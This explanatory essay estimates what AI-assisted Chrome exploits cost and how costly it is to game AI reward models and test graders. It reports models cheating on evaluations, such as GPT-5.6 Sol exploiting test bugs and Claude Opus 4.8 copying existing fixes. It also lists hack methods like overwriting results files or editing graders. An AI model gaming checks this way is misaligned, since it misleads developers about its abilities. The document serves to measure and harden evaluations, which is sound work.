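The security company Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* describes a task closer to an attacker's job. A researcher had Opus 4.6 attack the copy of Chrome built into Discord, a chat application. That copy was nine major versions out of date, so the model could use flaws that Google had already patched. The work took a week, $2,283 in computing and about 20 hours of the researcher's time, mostly spent noticing that the model was stuck and redirecting it. At the paper's hourly rates, the researcher's time would add $2,000 to $5,000. A real attacker would also have needed a way to deliver the exploit through Discord's website.

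Three months later the researcher repeated the experiment with newer models and a newer version of Chrome, again using patched flaws. Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, on its most powerful setting, finished an exploit for the renderer in three days with few interventions. The same model on a medium setting and xAI's Grok 4.5 both got stuck, and the researcher stopped them. The successful run read about 2.1 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), close to the 2.3 billion in the Discord experiment, so it saved the researcher's attention more than it saved computing.

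### A Chrome chain in six days

The largest published test of AI on a full chain comes from XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. Between 2 and 7 August 2026, its team combined three previously unknown flaws to get from an ordinary web page to running a program on a Windows computer. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, says Google's payment for the chain was the first $250,000 award for a Chrome full chain under the April 2026 rules. Google has fixed all three flaws, and XBOW knows of no attack that used them.

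Google's $250,000 payment for an AI-assisted Chrome exploit was not a record, though Cubbins (2026) called it one in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*. Google had paid the same sum a year earlier for an escape from Chrome's sandbox (Paganini, 2025, *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward*). In 2022 it had paid $605,000 for a set of five Android flaws (Хакер, 2025, *ИБ-специалист получил 250 000 долларов за уязвимость обхода песочницы в Chrome*). XBOW's own claim to a "first" applies only to a set of rules that was then four months old.

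The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) stresses that anyone could buy access to the model XBOW used, GPT-5.6 Sol. The team spent about $40,000 on the model and gave separate groups of AI agents narrow tasks in parallel. According to IlSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI*, people chose the targets, interpreted the results and decided which findings to combine. Dolan-Gavitt said the work took a good deal of human expertise and judgement, and Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile* accordingly warns against concluding that a model could repeat it alone.

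Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before such models existed, a Chrome chain would have taken a team of four between six and nine months. XBOW's first attempt with AI had taken two months. Compared with his estimate, the elapsed time fell by a factor of 30 to 45, but the cost fell by less. Four people working for six to nine months put in roughly 3,800 to 5,800 hours, which would cost between $384,000 and $1.44 million at $100 to $250 an hour. The $40,000 covers only the models. If four people also worked twelve hours a day for the six days, their time would add $29,000 to $72,000, bringing the total to between $69,000 and $112,000. On these assumptions, XBOW's chain was about six to thirteen times cheaper than one built by hand. The estimate of six to nine months comes from XBOW, which gains from showing how much its method saves.

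Other chains took longer. Calif, the company behind the iPhone jailbreaks, used Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's Codex on a chain of five Chrome flaws. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that the work took three months part-time and earned $117,000 in total rewards. A practitioner who attacked Safari with GPT-5.4 found that the model could identify flaws and help combine them, but he had to know which ones an attacker could use (Security Boulevard's *Hacking Safari with GPT 5.4* (2026)).

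Anthropic's latest results suggest that models will need less of this help. On 27 October 2026 the company reported that an unreleased Claude model had built five attacks on widely used software. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes one that opened the Calculator program on a Mac after Chrome loaded a web page, with no further action by the user. According to IT之家's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战*, the model found the flaws and wrote the code by itself after an initial prompt. The Windows attack could only crash the machine, and the Android attack required physical access to the phone. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) notes that The Hacker News could not find the Android fix in public records. Anthropic, which sells powerful models, concluded that defenders need them too. Its results don't include a compute bill or the number of failed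 attempts, so they don't show what an attack costs.

### How far each cost has fallen

The table divides each compute bill by the number of successes. A dash means that the table has no figure.

| Task | Model | Successes | Compute bill | Bill per success | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in OpenBSD | Mythos Preview | 24 to 48 (assumed) | under $20,000 | under $417 to $833 | – |
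| Exploit Firefox with defences removed | Opus 4.6 | 2 | $4,000 | $2,000 | – |
| Exploit known V8 flaws | Mythos Preview | 21 of 41 | $36,428 | $1,735 | occasional hints |
| Exploit known V8 flaws | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 41 | $3,075 | $1,538 | occasional hints |
| Exploit Discord's outdated Chrome | Opus 4.6 | 1 | $2,283 | $2,283 | about 20 hours |
| Full chain against current Chrome | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 | – |

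In every group's measurements, an exploit for an already discovered flaw cost between $1,500 and $2,300 in computing. A full chain built from new flaws cost about twenty times as much. All the figures include failures within the campaign, but XBOW's leaves out its earlier two-month attempt, and none includes projects that companies abandoned and never wrote about. The bugonomics paper warns of this bias, since firms have a strong incentive to publish their successes.

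The closest older measurement for single exploits is from RAND, whose group took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. If those were one person's eight-hour days, the labour would cost $17,600 to $44,000 at the same rates. The Discord exploit cost $4,300 to $7,300 including the researcher's time, a sixth to a quarter as much. The comparison favours the AI because it had patches describing each flaw, although RAND's group may have worked on easier software.

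It is harder to say how much the cost of finding a flaw has fallen, because nobody has published the cost of searching the same code with and without AI. Google cut its base award from as much as $7,000 to $500 and later raised it to $2,000, which suggests a large drop. Attackers and defenders compete most directly in finding flaws, because either side can search Chrome's public code with much the same tools.

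### Chrome's 1,072 fixes

Google has used its own tools on a large scale. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. Earlier in the year, AI found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and could have let an attacker who controlled the renderer read files on the user's computer.

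If Chrome contains a fixed number of flaws, each fix leaves fewer for attackers, and the next flaw should cost more to find. The fall in Chrome's security fixes from 536 to 230 is weak evidence that flaws are running out. Google reported 370 fixes in the first release of Chrome 151 and, in September, 230 in the first release of Chrome 153. But Google was moving to a new major version every two weeks at the time, and a shorter interval leaves room for fewer fixes. The count for Chrome 149 and 150 may also include later updates to those versions.

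Later discoveries added to the evidence that Chrome had a larger stock of flaws. XBOW found its three in August, after the 1,072 fixes. In September Google patched a V8 flaw that attackers were already exploiting, for which an outside researcher had earned $1,000 (HotHardware's *Billions Of Chrome Users Urged To Update Now Over $1K 0-Day Flaw*). In October Anthropic disclosed that Google had registered 62 Chrome vulnerabilities from Anthropic's reports, including 13 sandbox escapes, and had fixed them by Chrome 156. Some of these flaws may have been new, because Chrome's developers keep adding code. Google says it also checks each change before release because scanning the whole browser cannot keep pace with the developers.

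Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same sum works for flaws. If one group finds n₁ flaws, a second finds n₂ independently, and m flaws appear on both lists, the total is about:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In a hypothetical example, if Google finds 500 flaws in Chrome, outside researchers find 100, and 50 are on both lists, the estimated total is 1,000 flaws, of which 550 are known. If both groups use similar models and so notice the same flaws, the overlap might rise to 80 and the estimate would fall to 625, although nothing in Chrome had changed. Google's duplicate reports may therefore make it seem that fewer flaws remain than actually do.

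A better test would run a new model over code that an older one had searched until it found nothing more. If the new model found few flaws, that would suggest few were left. If it found many, that would show the older model had found only the flaws it was able to detect. Anthropic's 62 vulnerabilities suggest that older tools do leave many flaws behind, since Google's tools had been scanning Chrome for months. However, Google has not said how many of the 62 its tools had missed.

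Fixing flaws does not immediately make users safer. A fix to Chrome appears in its public code weeks before it reaches most users, and attackers can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Google is testing two security releases a week to shorten the delay. Applications such as Discord, which include their own copies of Chrome, can lag much further behind. Publishing a thousand fixes in two versions therefore also helps anyone who can turn an old flaw into an exploit for a few thousand dollars.

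### The half-day

Cheaper discovery also shortens the time that a secret exploit stays useful. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, Claudia d'Antoine (2026), chief executive of the offensive security research firm Margin Research, coined the term *half-day* for a zero-day exploit against software that AI models search so intensively that somebody else will probably find the flaw soon. For a short time, a half-day is worth as much as any other zero-day. After that, the software's maker may have patched the flaw, or a rival may have the exploit too.

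The effect of a shorter exploit life on the price depends on how long the customer needs access. Suppose that access to a target is worth $100,000 a month. Ignoring interest, an exploit that lasts seven years on average, as in RAND's data, is worth $8.4 million to a customer who wants access for as long as the exploit works. If the chance that someone finds and fixes the flaw is 20 per cent a month, the exploit lasts five months on average and is worth $500,000. A police force that needs access to one phone for one month would pay about $100,000 in either case, so long as it could use the exploit at once.

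A customer who needs access all year would have to replace that half-day two or three times. It then makes sense to pay for a supplier who can keep producing exploits, and d'Antoine expects teams with automated tools to displace the lone researcher who sells one perfect exploit. She also expects supply to swing quickly between surplus and shortage as new models appear. Her firm would gain if customers believed her and bought from established suppliers. Her evidence includes a claim that Apple had paused its bounty programme, but Apple had only capped the number of open reports per researcher.

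Half-days are not entirely new. Miller's PowerPoint flaw lost its value when Microsoft patched it 24 days after its discovery, long before AI could search for flaws. No one has yet published a new measurement of how often two parties find the same flaw, and d'Antoine's argument depends on that rate. The many duplicate reports that software makers receive support her argument, but they concern the flaws that are easiest to find.

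### Why the top offers can still rise

The bugonomics paper, written in May 2026, predicts that unverified reports will become cheap, reports with proof and a tested fix will earn more, and exploit chains fit for real operations will stay expensive. A model that finds flaws cheaply supplies only part of what buyers of these chains pay for. Google's April 2026 awards are consistent with this prediction, since Google cut the base award but kept the bonus for a full Chrome chain.

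XBOW's chain tested this prediction three months later. It opened the Calculator on a test machine, and XBOW did not have to hide it from a victim, keep access after a restart, or maintain it through Chrome's updates. To that extent, it is consistent with the prediction. But a full Chrome chain was itself among the hard products in May, and a small team has since built one for perhaps $100,000. Harder exploits are becoming cheap, so anyone who argues that value stays with the hardest ones has to specify which those are in a given month. d'Antoine goes further and says the days of "exquisite, hand-crafted exploits" are over or nearly so. Her reasoning applies most strongly to popular phones and browsers, which models search the hardest and which are also at the top of the brokers' lists.

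A large fall in the cost of making an exploit may barely change its price. In the earlier illustration of the bargaining model, an exploit cost $1 million, the buyer valued it at $5 million, and an equal split of the gain gave a price of $3 million. If AI cuts the cost by 90 per cent, to $100,000, the price falls by only 15 per cent, to $2.55 million. If the buyer's value also rises to $6 million, the price is $3.05 million, slightly more than before AI cut the cost.

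The price would fall much further if cheap tools brought in rival sellers. If the seller's share of the gain fell from a half to a tenth and the exploit were still worth $5 million to the buyer, the price would be $590,000. If the seller kept half the gain but the exploit were a half-day worth only $1 million to the buyer, the price would be $550,000. Prices should fall first for exploits that many people can now make. They may take much longer to fall for zero-click phone chains, for which Crowdfense was still offering $7 million in April 2026.

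A broker's headline figure is the price it offers for an exploit of the most difficult product on its list. Schechter's cost to break is the lowest expected cost of a successful attack, and the two can move in opposite directions. If phone makers harden their newest models while AI cuts the cost of attacking everything else, the top offer will rise even as most software becomes cheaper to attack. Someone who judged security by the top offer would wrongly conclude that most software had become harder to attack.

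In April 2026 Crowdfense was offering up to $1.5 million for a full chain against desktop Chrome. Four months later XBOW built one for about 5% to 8% of that sum, if the assumptions about its team's hours are right. Part of the gap is the cost of the extra work needed to make the more finished product Crowdfense wanted. The rest depends on how much the customer wants the exploit and how few people can supply it.

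## What it costs to game an AI system's training signals and tests

XBOW's Chrome chain had a buyer, so an analyst could compare its price with the cost of building it. Nobody openly buys hacks of reward models or test suites, so researchers have to measure directly how hard a proxy is to game. They have measured how far training moves a model before its answers get worse, how many training steps pass before it cheats regularly, and what share of its attempts are cheats. Only some of these measure the effort a hack takes. The share of attempts that are cheats can fall because hacking has become harder or because the model tries it less often.

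### Distance from the starting model

The earliest of these measurements is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studied reward models, which score answers in place of human raters, and how far a developer can optimise against one before the answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the language model's answers with the large reward model, treating that score as the true reward.

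They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one the proxy scores highest. *Reinforcement learning* changes the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the optimised model and the starting model. For each answer, this takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after optimisation and its probability before, and then averages over the optimised model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

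KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives 10 nats. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in true reward over the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is how fast true reward rises at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gain at d = 1, and the formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

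They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

True reward rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. At the peak the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives:

d* = α / 2β, where R = α² / 4β

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives:

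d* = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β × d*

Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, so the improvement came almost entirely from the smaller β. The table uses invented figures, with α equal to 1, to show the effect of cutting β by a fifth.

| Method | β | Peak distance d* | KL at the peak | True reward at the peak | Answers sampled (n) |
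|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 nats | 1.00 | 147 |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 nats | 1.25 | 1,400 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 2.7 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20.1 nats | 1.79 | – |

For best-of-n, the better proxy raises the peak reward by a quarter, but the developer must sample more than nine times as many answers to reach it. The peak therefore behaves like a cost to exploit, since it marks how much optimisation a proxy can take before more does harm. In reinforcement learning, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when unconstrained, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. For the proxies in the table, reaching the better one's peak would take about 65 per cent more training.

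Nats cannot be compared across optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially at a low KL. A proxy that withstands 10 nats of one kind of optimisation might fail at 5 nats of another.

They found that a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not game the proxy any sooner. This is only limited reassurance, because they tried just two sizes and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that their formulas may break down for models that can.

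*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. With win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of true reward, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### Repairing a reward model with more data

Developers can repair a reward model by collecting new judgements on the optimised model's answers and training a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of doing this k times during one long training run:

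R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At a given distance, each doubling of k adds the same amount, about 0.69βd, so going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at k × exp(α/β − 1), so ten reward models would let training go ten times as far before the answers got worse. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Gao and colleagues did not test that assumption and expected it to fail once k became large. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that retraining slows the damage but that the gains shrink with each round.

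The amount of data matters too. Gao and colleagues found that a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher true reward and less harm from over-optimisation, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

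√min(log M, K)

If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of m random answers beats the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so they cannot support a larger gain than choosing the best of those, however hard the developer optimises. A model that has moved only K nats also cannot gain more than about √(2K) standard deviations.

The test used proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the people. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward closely followed √log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Log M fitted that proxy's results almost as well, at 0.990, so they cannot show which formula is right. With error-free labels, √log M was more clearly the better fit for the larger proxies. The experiment selected and reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did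 not train a language model on the proxy.

On this formula, five hundred times as much data raises √log M by only 40 per cent, so buying more ratings is a poor way to get a much better model. The result for resistance to gaming is more encouraging. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with log M. Since K is close to log n − 1 for best-of-n sampling, the number of answers a developer can safely sample grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. To gain robustness, the developer has to pay for human judgements, while the optimiser only needs generated answers, which are much cheaper.

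### Training steps before cheating takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measures how much training it takes to reach the *onset* of reward hacking on coding tasks graded by a program. It defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. The data come from 325 training runs of two versions of the open model Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using graders with known loopholes.

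The hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark, while others that rarely hacked at first found the loophole and then used it constantly. Repeated runs with identical settings also differed. More attempts per problem and putting easy problems before hard ones both brought the onset forward. Deng and colleagues delayed the onset by 96.6 per cent by reordering the same problems.

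The onset measures the difficulty of gaming a grader in training steps, but it also depends on how the developer trains the model. Reordering the problems nearly doubled it without closing any loopholes. Comparing two graders by their onset would therefore require the same model, problems, problem order and learning settings, with each run repeated several times. Across the whole data set, a run took an average of 28 hours on one graphics processor and about 59,000 attempts, so such a comparison is practical for small models.

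Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from a few small runs and predicts the onset under new settings. Its predictions were typically off by 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate based on five real runs with the target settings. It has been tried on only one family of small models and only on programming problems.

Prior knowledge of hacks can make a grader much easier to exploit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed grader during reinforcement learning. When the researchers first trained models on about 15,600 examples, of which fewer than 200 (1.2 per cent) contained a hack, all of these models learned to exploit the grader within 100 steps, although it was no weaker than before. Two of them reached hacking rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training.

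More training does not always produce more hacking either. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), doubling the training on an easier set of problems from 400 to 800 steps left the hacking rate nearly unchanged. If the rate levels off below one half, hacking never reaches the onset as Deng and colleagues define it, so the number of training steps to onset is undefined.

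### Scores that depend on how cheating counts

Most published figures describe finished models rather than training runs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before XBOW used it against Chrome. The test was meant to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and its time-horizon estimate depended on how it counted those attempts.

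| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks, which were already scarce. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

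The figures are the hours an honest person would need for the task, not the effort a model needs to cheat. A model that finds the answer in a hidden file may finish in minutes. METR adds that its prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured rate depends partly on the tester's choices.

Cheating may also be frequent without adding much to a score. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited attempts on SWE-bench Pro, a test in which models must change real software so that it passes hidden checks. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cursor found that in 63 per cent of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. After Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Looked-up fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but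 the model lost only 14, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking anything up.

### Tests that reject correct answers

A test can be flawed without being easy to game. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of an older, 500-problem test of the same kind. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138, about 82 problems, were flawed, mostly because the checks were too strict. Some checks required a particular function name or extra features that were missing from the problem description. Such checks make an honest model's score too low.

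Tests can also reward memorization. Every model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some problems, so it had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. A model that remembers the required function name passes a check that a better programmer who doesn't know the name would fail, even though no one has found a loophole in the grader.

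OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4 per cent of the test), and human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1 per cent). An independent audit described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

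Only one of OpenAI's categories of flaw, tests that check too little of the requested feature, lets a wrong answer pass. The agents judged this the main problem in 4.1 per cent of the tasks (about 30), and the engineers in 9.4 per cent (about 69). The headline figure of 30 per cent therefore mostly counts tasks that are unfair to honest models. It also excludes the copied fixes that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, led the ranking site Artificial Analysis to drop the test.

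The audits show some of the work needed to check a proxy. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. They confirmed at most 249 broken tasks, which is at least 5.7 reviews for each one. Repairing those tasks also requires someone to rewrite the checks.

### Cheating before and after repair

Several groups in 2026 measured how often models cheat before and after repairs to the grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents multi-step tasks with software tools and counts how often they take an illegitimate shortcut. Restricting which files the agents could reach and protecting the grading process, among other repairs, cut the rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The agents solved about 83 per cent of the tasks both before and after the repairs. Before the repairs, these shortcuts were rare in tasks of one or two steps and much more common in tasks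 of five.

Other researchers told models to cheat, which measures ability rather than inclination. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that reads a test's code, looks for flaws and writes an exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten widely used tests and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. One nine-line exploit worked on almost every task in SWE-bench, so the effort per task was close to zero. On four tests without fatal design flaws, repeated repairs cut the share of tasks BenchJack could hack from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent.

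*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automated the repairs with three AI agents. A hacker agent tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the grader to block the hack, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. The method was tested on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. When told to cheat, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 39 per cent of the time before the repairs and 17 per cent after. Its pass rate on honest attempts also fell, from 76.1 to 65.2 per cent.

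The same loss was far worse on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors. To save computing, Zhong and colleagues checked repairs against one stored solution instead of using a solver. Cheating fell to zero, but the final grader also rejected every honest attempt until they had the fixer relax it. A grader that rejects every attempt has a cheating rate of zero, so that rate has to be reported with the rate of honest passes.

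In October, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They moved the grading into a separate workspace that the agent cannot alter, and ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with weaker models than their later attackers. The table gives the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 succeeded when told to cheat. SETA is a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks.

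| Test | Grader's code hidden | Grader's code visible | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |

The repairs worked well when the attacker could not read the grader's code, but much less well when it could. On KernelBench, no hacks succeeded against the repaired grader when its code was hidden, while four out of five attempts succeeded when the attacker could read it. Hidden code is the more realistic condition for a test that a model takes only once. But a model in training makes many thousands of attempts and may learn how the grader works without reading it.

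Zeng and colleagues also had Opus 5 try already published hacks. On Terminal Bench, these succeeded in 95.4 per cent of attempts before the repairs and 5.2 per cent afterwards. As with n-days and zero-days, stopping known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones, and a developer who replayed only the published hacks would have thought the grader much safer than it was.

Later rounds of repair achieved less than early ones. When Opus 5 could see the grader's code, its success rate at gaming Terminal Bench was 96.1 per cent after the grading moved to its own workspace, 76.8 per cent after two rounds of repair, 67.0 per cent after ten and 63.1 per cent after fifteen. The first two rounds removed an average of almost 10 percentage points each, and the last five removed less than one each. Flaws remained, since Opus 5 still succeeded more often than not, but the weaker model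 that searched for them had probably found most of those it could. Google's tools had similarly left flaws in Chrome for newer models to find.

Two papers describe the same 3,632 confirmed cheating attempts but report different numbers of hackable tasks. Zhong and colleagues found hackable graders in 323 of 1,968 tasks (16 per cent) across five test collections, while Zeng and colleagues reported 409 of 1,860 (22 per cent). All of the difference comes from the Terminal Bench family, perhaps because the two groups removed duplicate tasks differently.

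### Attempts per hack

The measurements use at least six units, and only some of them express the effort of gaming a proxy.

| Source | Unit | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | nats of KL, or answers sampled | cost of over-optimising a reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | comparisons | cost to the developer of a better reward model |
| Deng and colleagues | training steps | cost, for a given way of training |
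| METR | hours of human work | ability, which cheating distorts |
| OpenAI | share of tasks that are broken | rate of flaws, mostly ones that reject correct answers |
| Wang and colleagues | share of tasks that are hackable | rate |
| Zhong and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues | share of attempts that succeed as hacks | rate |

None of these is the monetary cost of one working hack, which Hacktron and XBOW could give for their browser exploits. Other areas of AI testing already measure the effort an attack takes. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports how much expert time it takes to defeat the safeguards on AI models.

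If an attacker is trying to cheat and every attempt has the same chance of success, p, each hack takes 1/p attempts on average, which gives a rough cost. On Terminal Bench with the grader's code hidden, the repairs by Zeng and colleagues raised this average from 1.4 attempts to 8.3. With the code visible, it rose only from 1.0 to 1.6. The conversion doesn't work for the 6.5 and 0.8 per cent rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, because agents with a task to do may see a shortcut and not take it. A long attempt by a strong model also costs more than a short one by a weak model.

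The assumption that every attempt has an equal chance of success does not hold in the Terminal Bench results. Opus 5 made three attempts on each of the 102 tasks with the grader's code hidden, and 37 of the 306 attempts succeeded after the repairs. All 37 were on the same 18 tasks, where a hack took about 1.5 attempts, roughly as many as before the repairs. All 252 attempts on the other 84 tasks failed, so the average of 8.3 attempts per hack describes neither group. Three failures on a task are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 63 per cent. Some of the 84 tasks may now be very hard to hack, while others might be hacked on a fourth attempt.

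## Building a cost-to-exploit measure for AI proxies

Outsiders cannot repeat the work of making a phone exploit, so they have to use its price as a stand-in for its cost. A developer who owns a grader can directly measure the cost of exploiting it by attacking it, recording what each working hack cost, fixing the flaw and running the same attacker again. There is no standard way to do this, but several research groups carried out parts of the process in 2026, and Zeng and colleagues came closest to doing all of it.

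### What has to stay fixed

The measurement applies to one exact version of a proxy, including the grader, the task description and the files a model can access. Every repair creates a new version that needs its own measurement. Zeng and colleagues froze each of their tests in three states: as published, after moving the grading into a separate workspace, and after all the repairs.

The developer also needs a check of the true goal that does not depend on the proxy, because an attacker may solve the task honestly by accident. When Zhong and colleagues told models to cheat, the models passed the graders 4,848 times, but an AI judge classed a quarter of these passes as honest solutions. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no false alarms, but this check could not reveal hacks that the judge had mistaken for honest work.

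Some hacks are easier to recognise than others. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) separates general hacks, such as editing the grader or inventing a results file, from those that exploit how a particular task is scored. In one example, the score stops improving once a language model's error falls to a set level. An agent can shorten training so that the error ends just within that level, then present this as an efficient schedule. A judge who doesn't know what real progress on the task looks like would probably accept it.

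The attacker is a particular model, and the developer has to specify its instructions, tools, budget and access. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, agents can read the task's files, run code and write the files that the grader scores, and their instructions do not mention evaluation or monitoring. Results for attackers who can read the grader's code belong in a separate column, because that access made a large difference on KernelBench.

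A developer can measure the effort needed to exploit a proxy in training steps, hours of expert work or money spent on computing. Money is the easiest to compare across models, but if a supplier halves its prices, a hack costs half as much even though neither the grader nor the attacker has changed. The developer should therefore record attempts and tokens as well.

### The cheapest method, including its failures

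Suppose each attempt with a given method costs c and succeeds independently with probability p. The expected cost of one working hack by that method is then c / p. The measure is the lowest such cost among all known methods. The figures in this table are invented.

| Method of attack | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Expected cost per hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the results file | $2 | 50% | $4 |
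| Replace the timer | $10 | 25% | $40 |
| Guess the hidden answers | $1 | 2% | $50 |

Hacking this grader costs $4 because an attacker can choose the cheapest of the three methods, just as intruders prefer a poorly defended firewall to a hardened phone. If the developer blocks the $4 attack, the cost of hacking the grader rises tenfold to $40, while the average cost of the available methods rises only from $31 to $45.

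A method's cost should include its failed runs, as with the OpenBSD flaw, so the method with the cheapest single run may not be the cheapest overall. The lowest of several rough estimates also tends to be low by luck, so the developer should rerun the cheapest method and use the new figure.

A collection of tasks needs more than one number, because otherwise a single broken task would set the cost for all of them. Across their three collections, Zeng and colleagues found 295 tasks that Claude Opus 5 could hack without seeing the grader's code. After the repairs, 94 of them could still be hacked within three attempts. A developer could publish the share of tasks that an attacker can hack for less than $1, $10 and $100. General hacks should be treated separately, because the attacker pays to find one once and can then use it everywhere.
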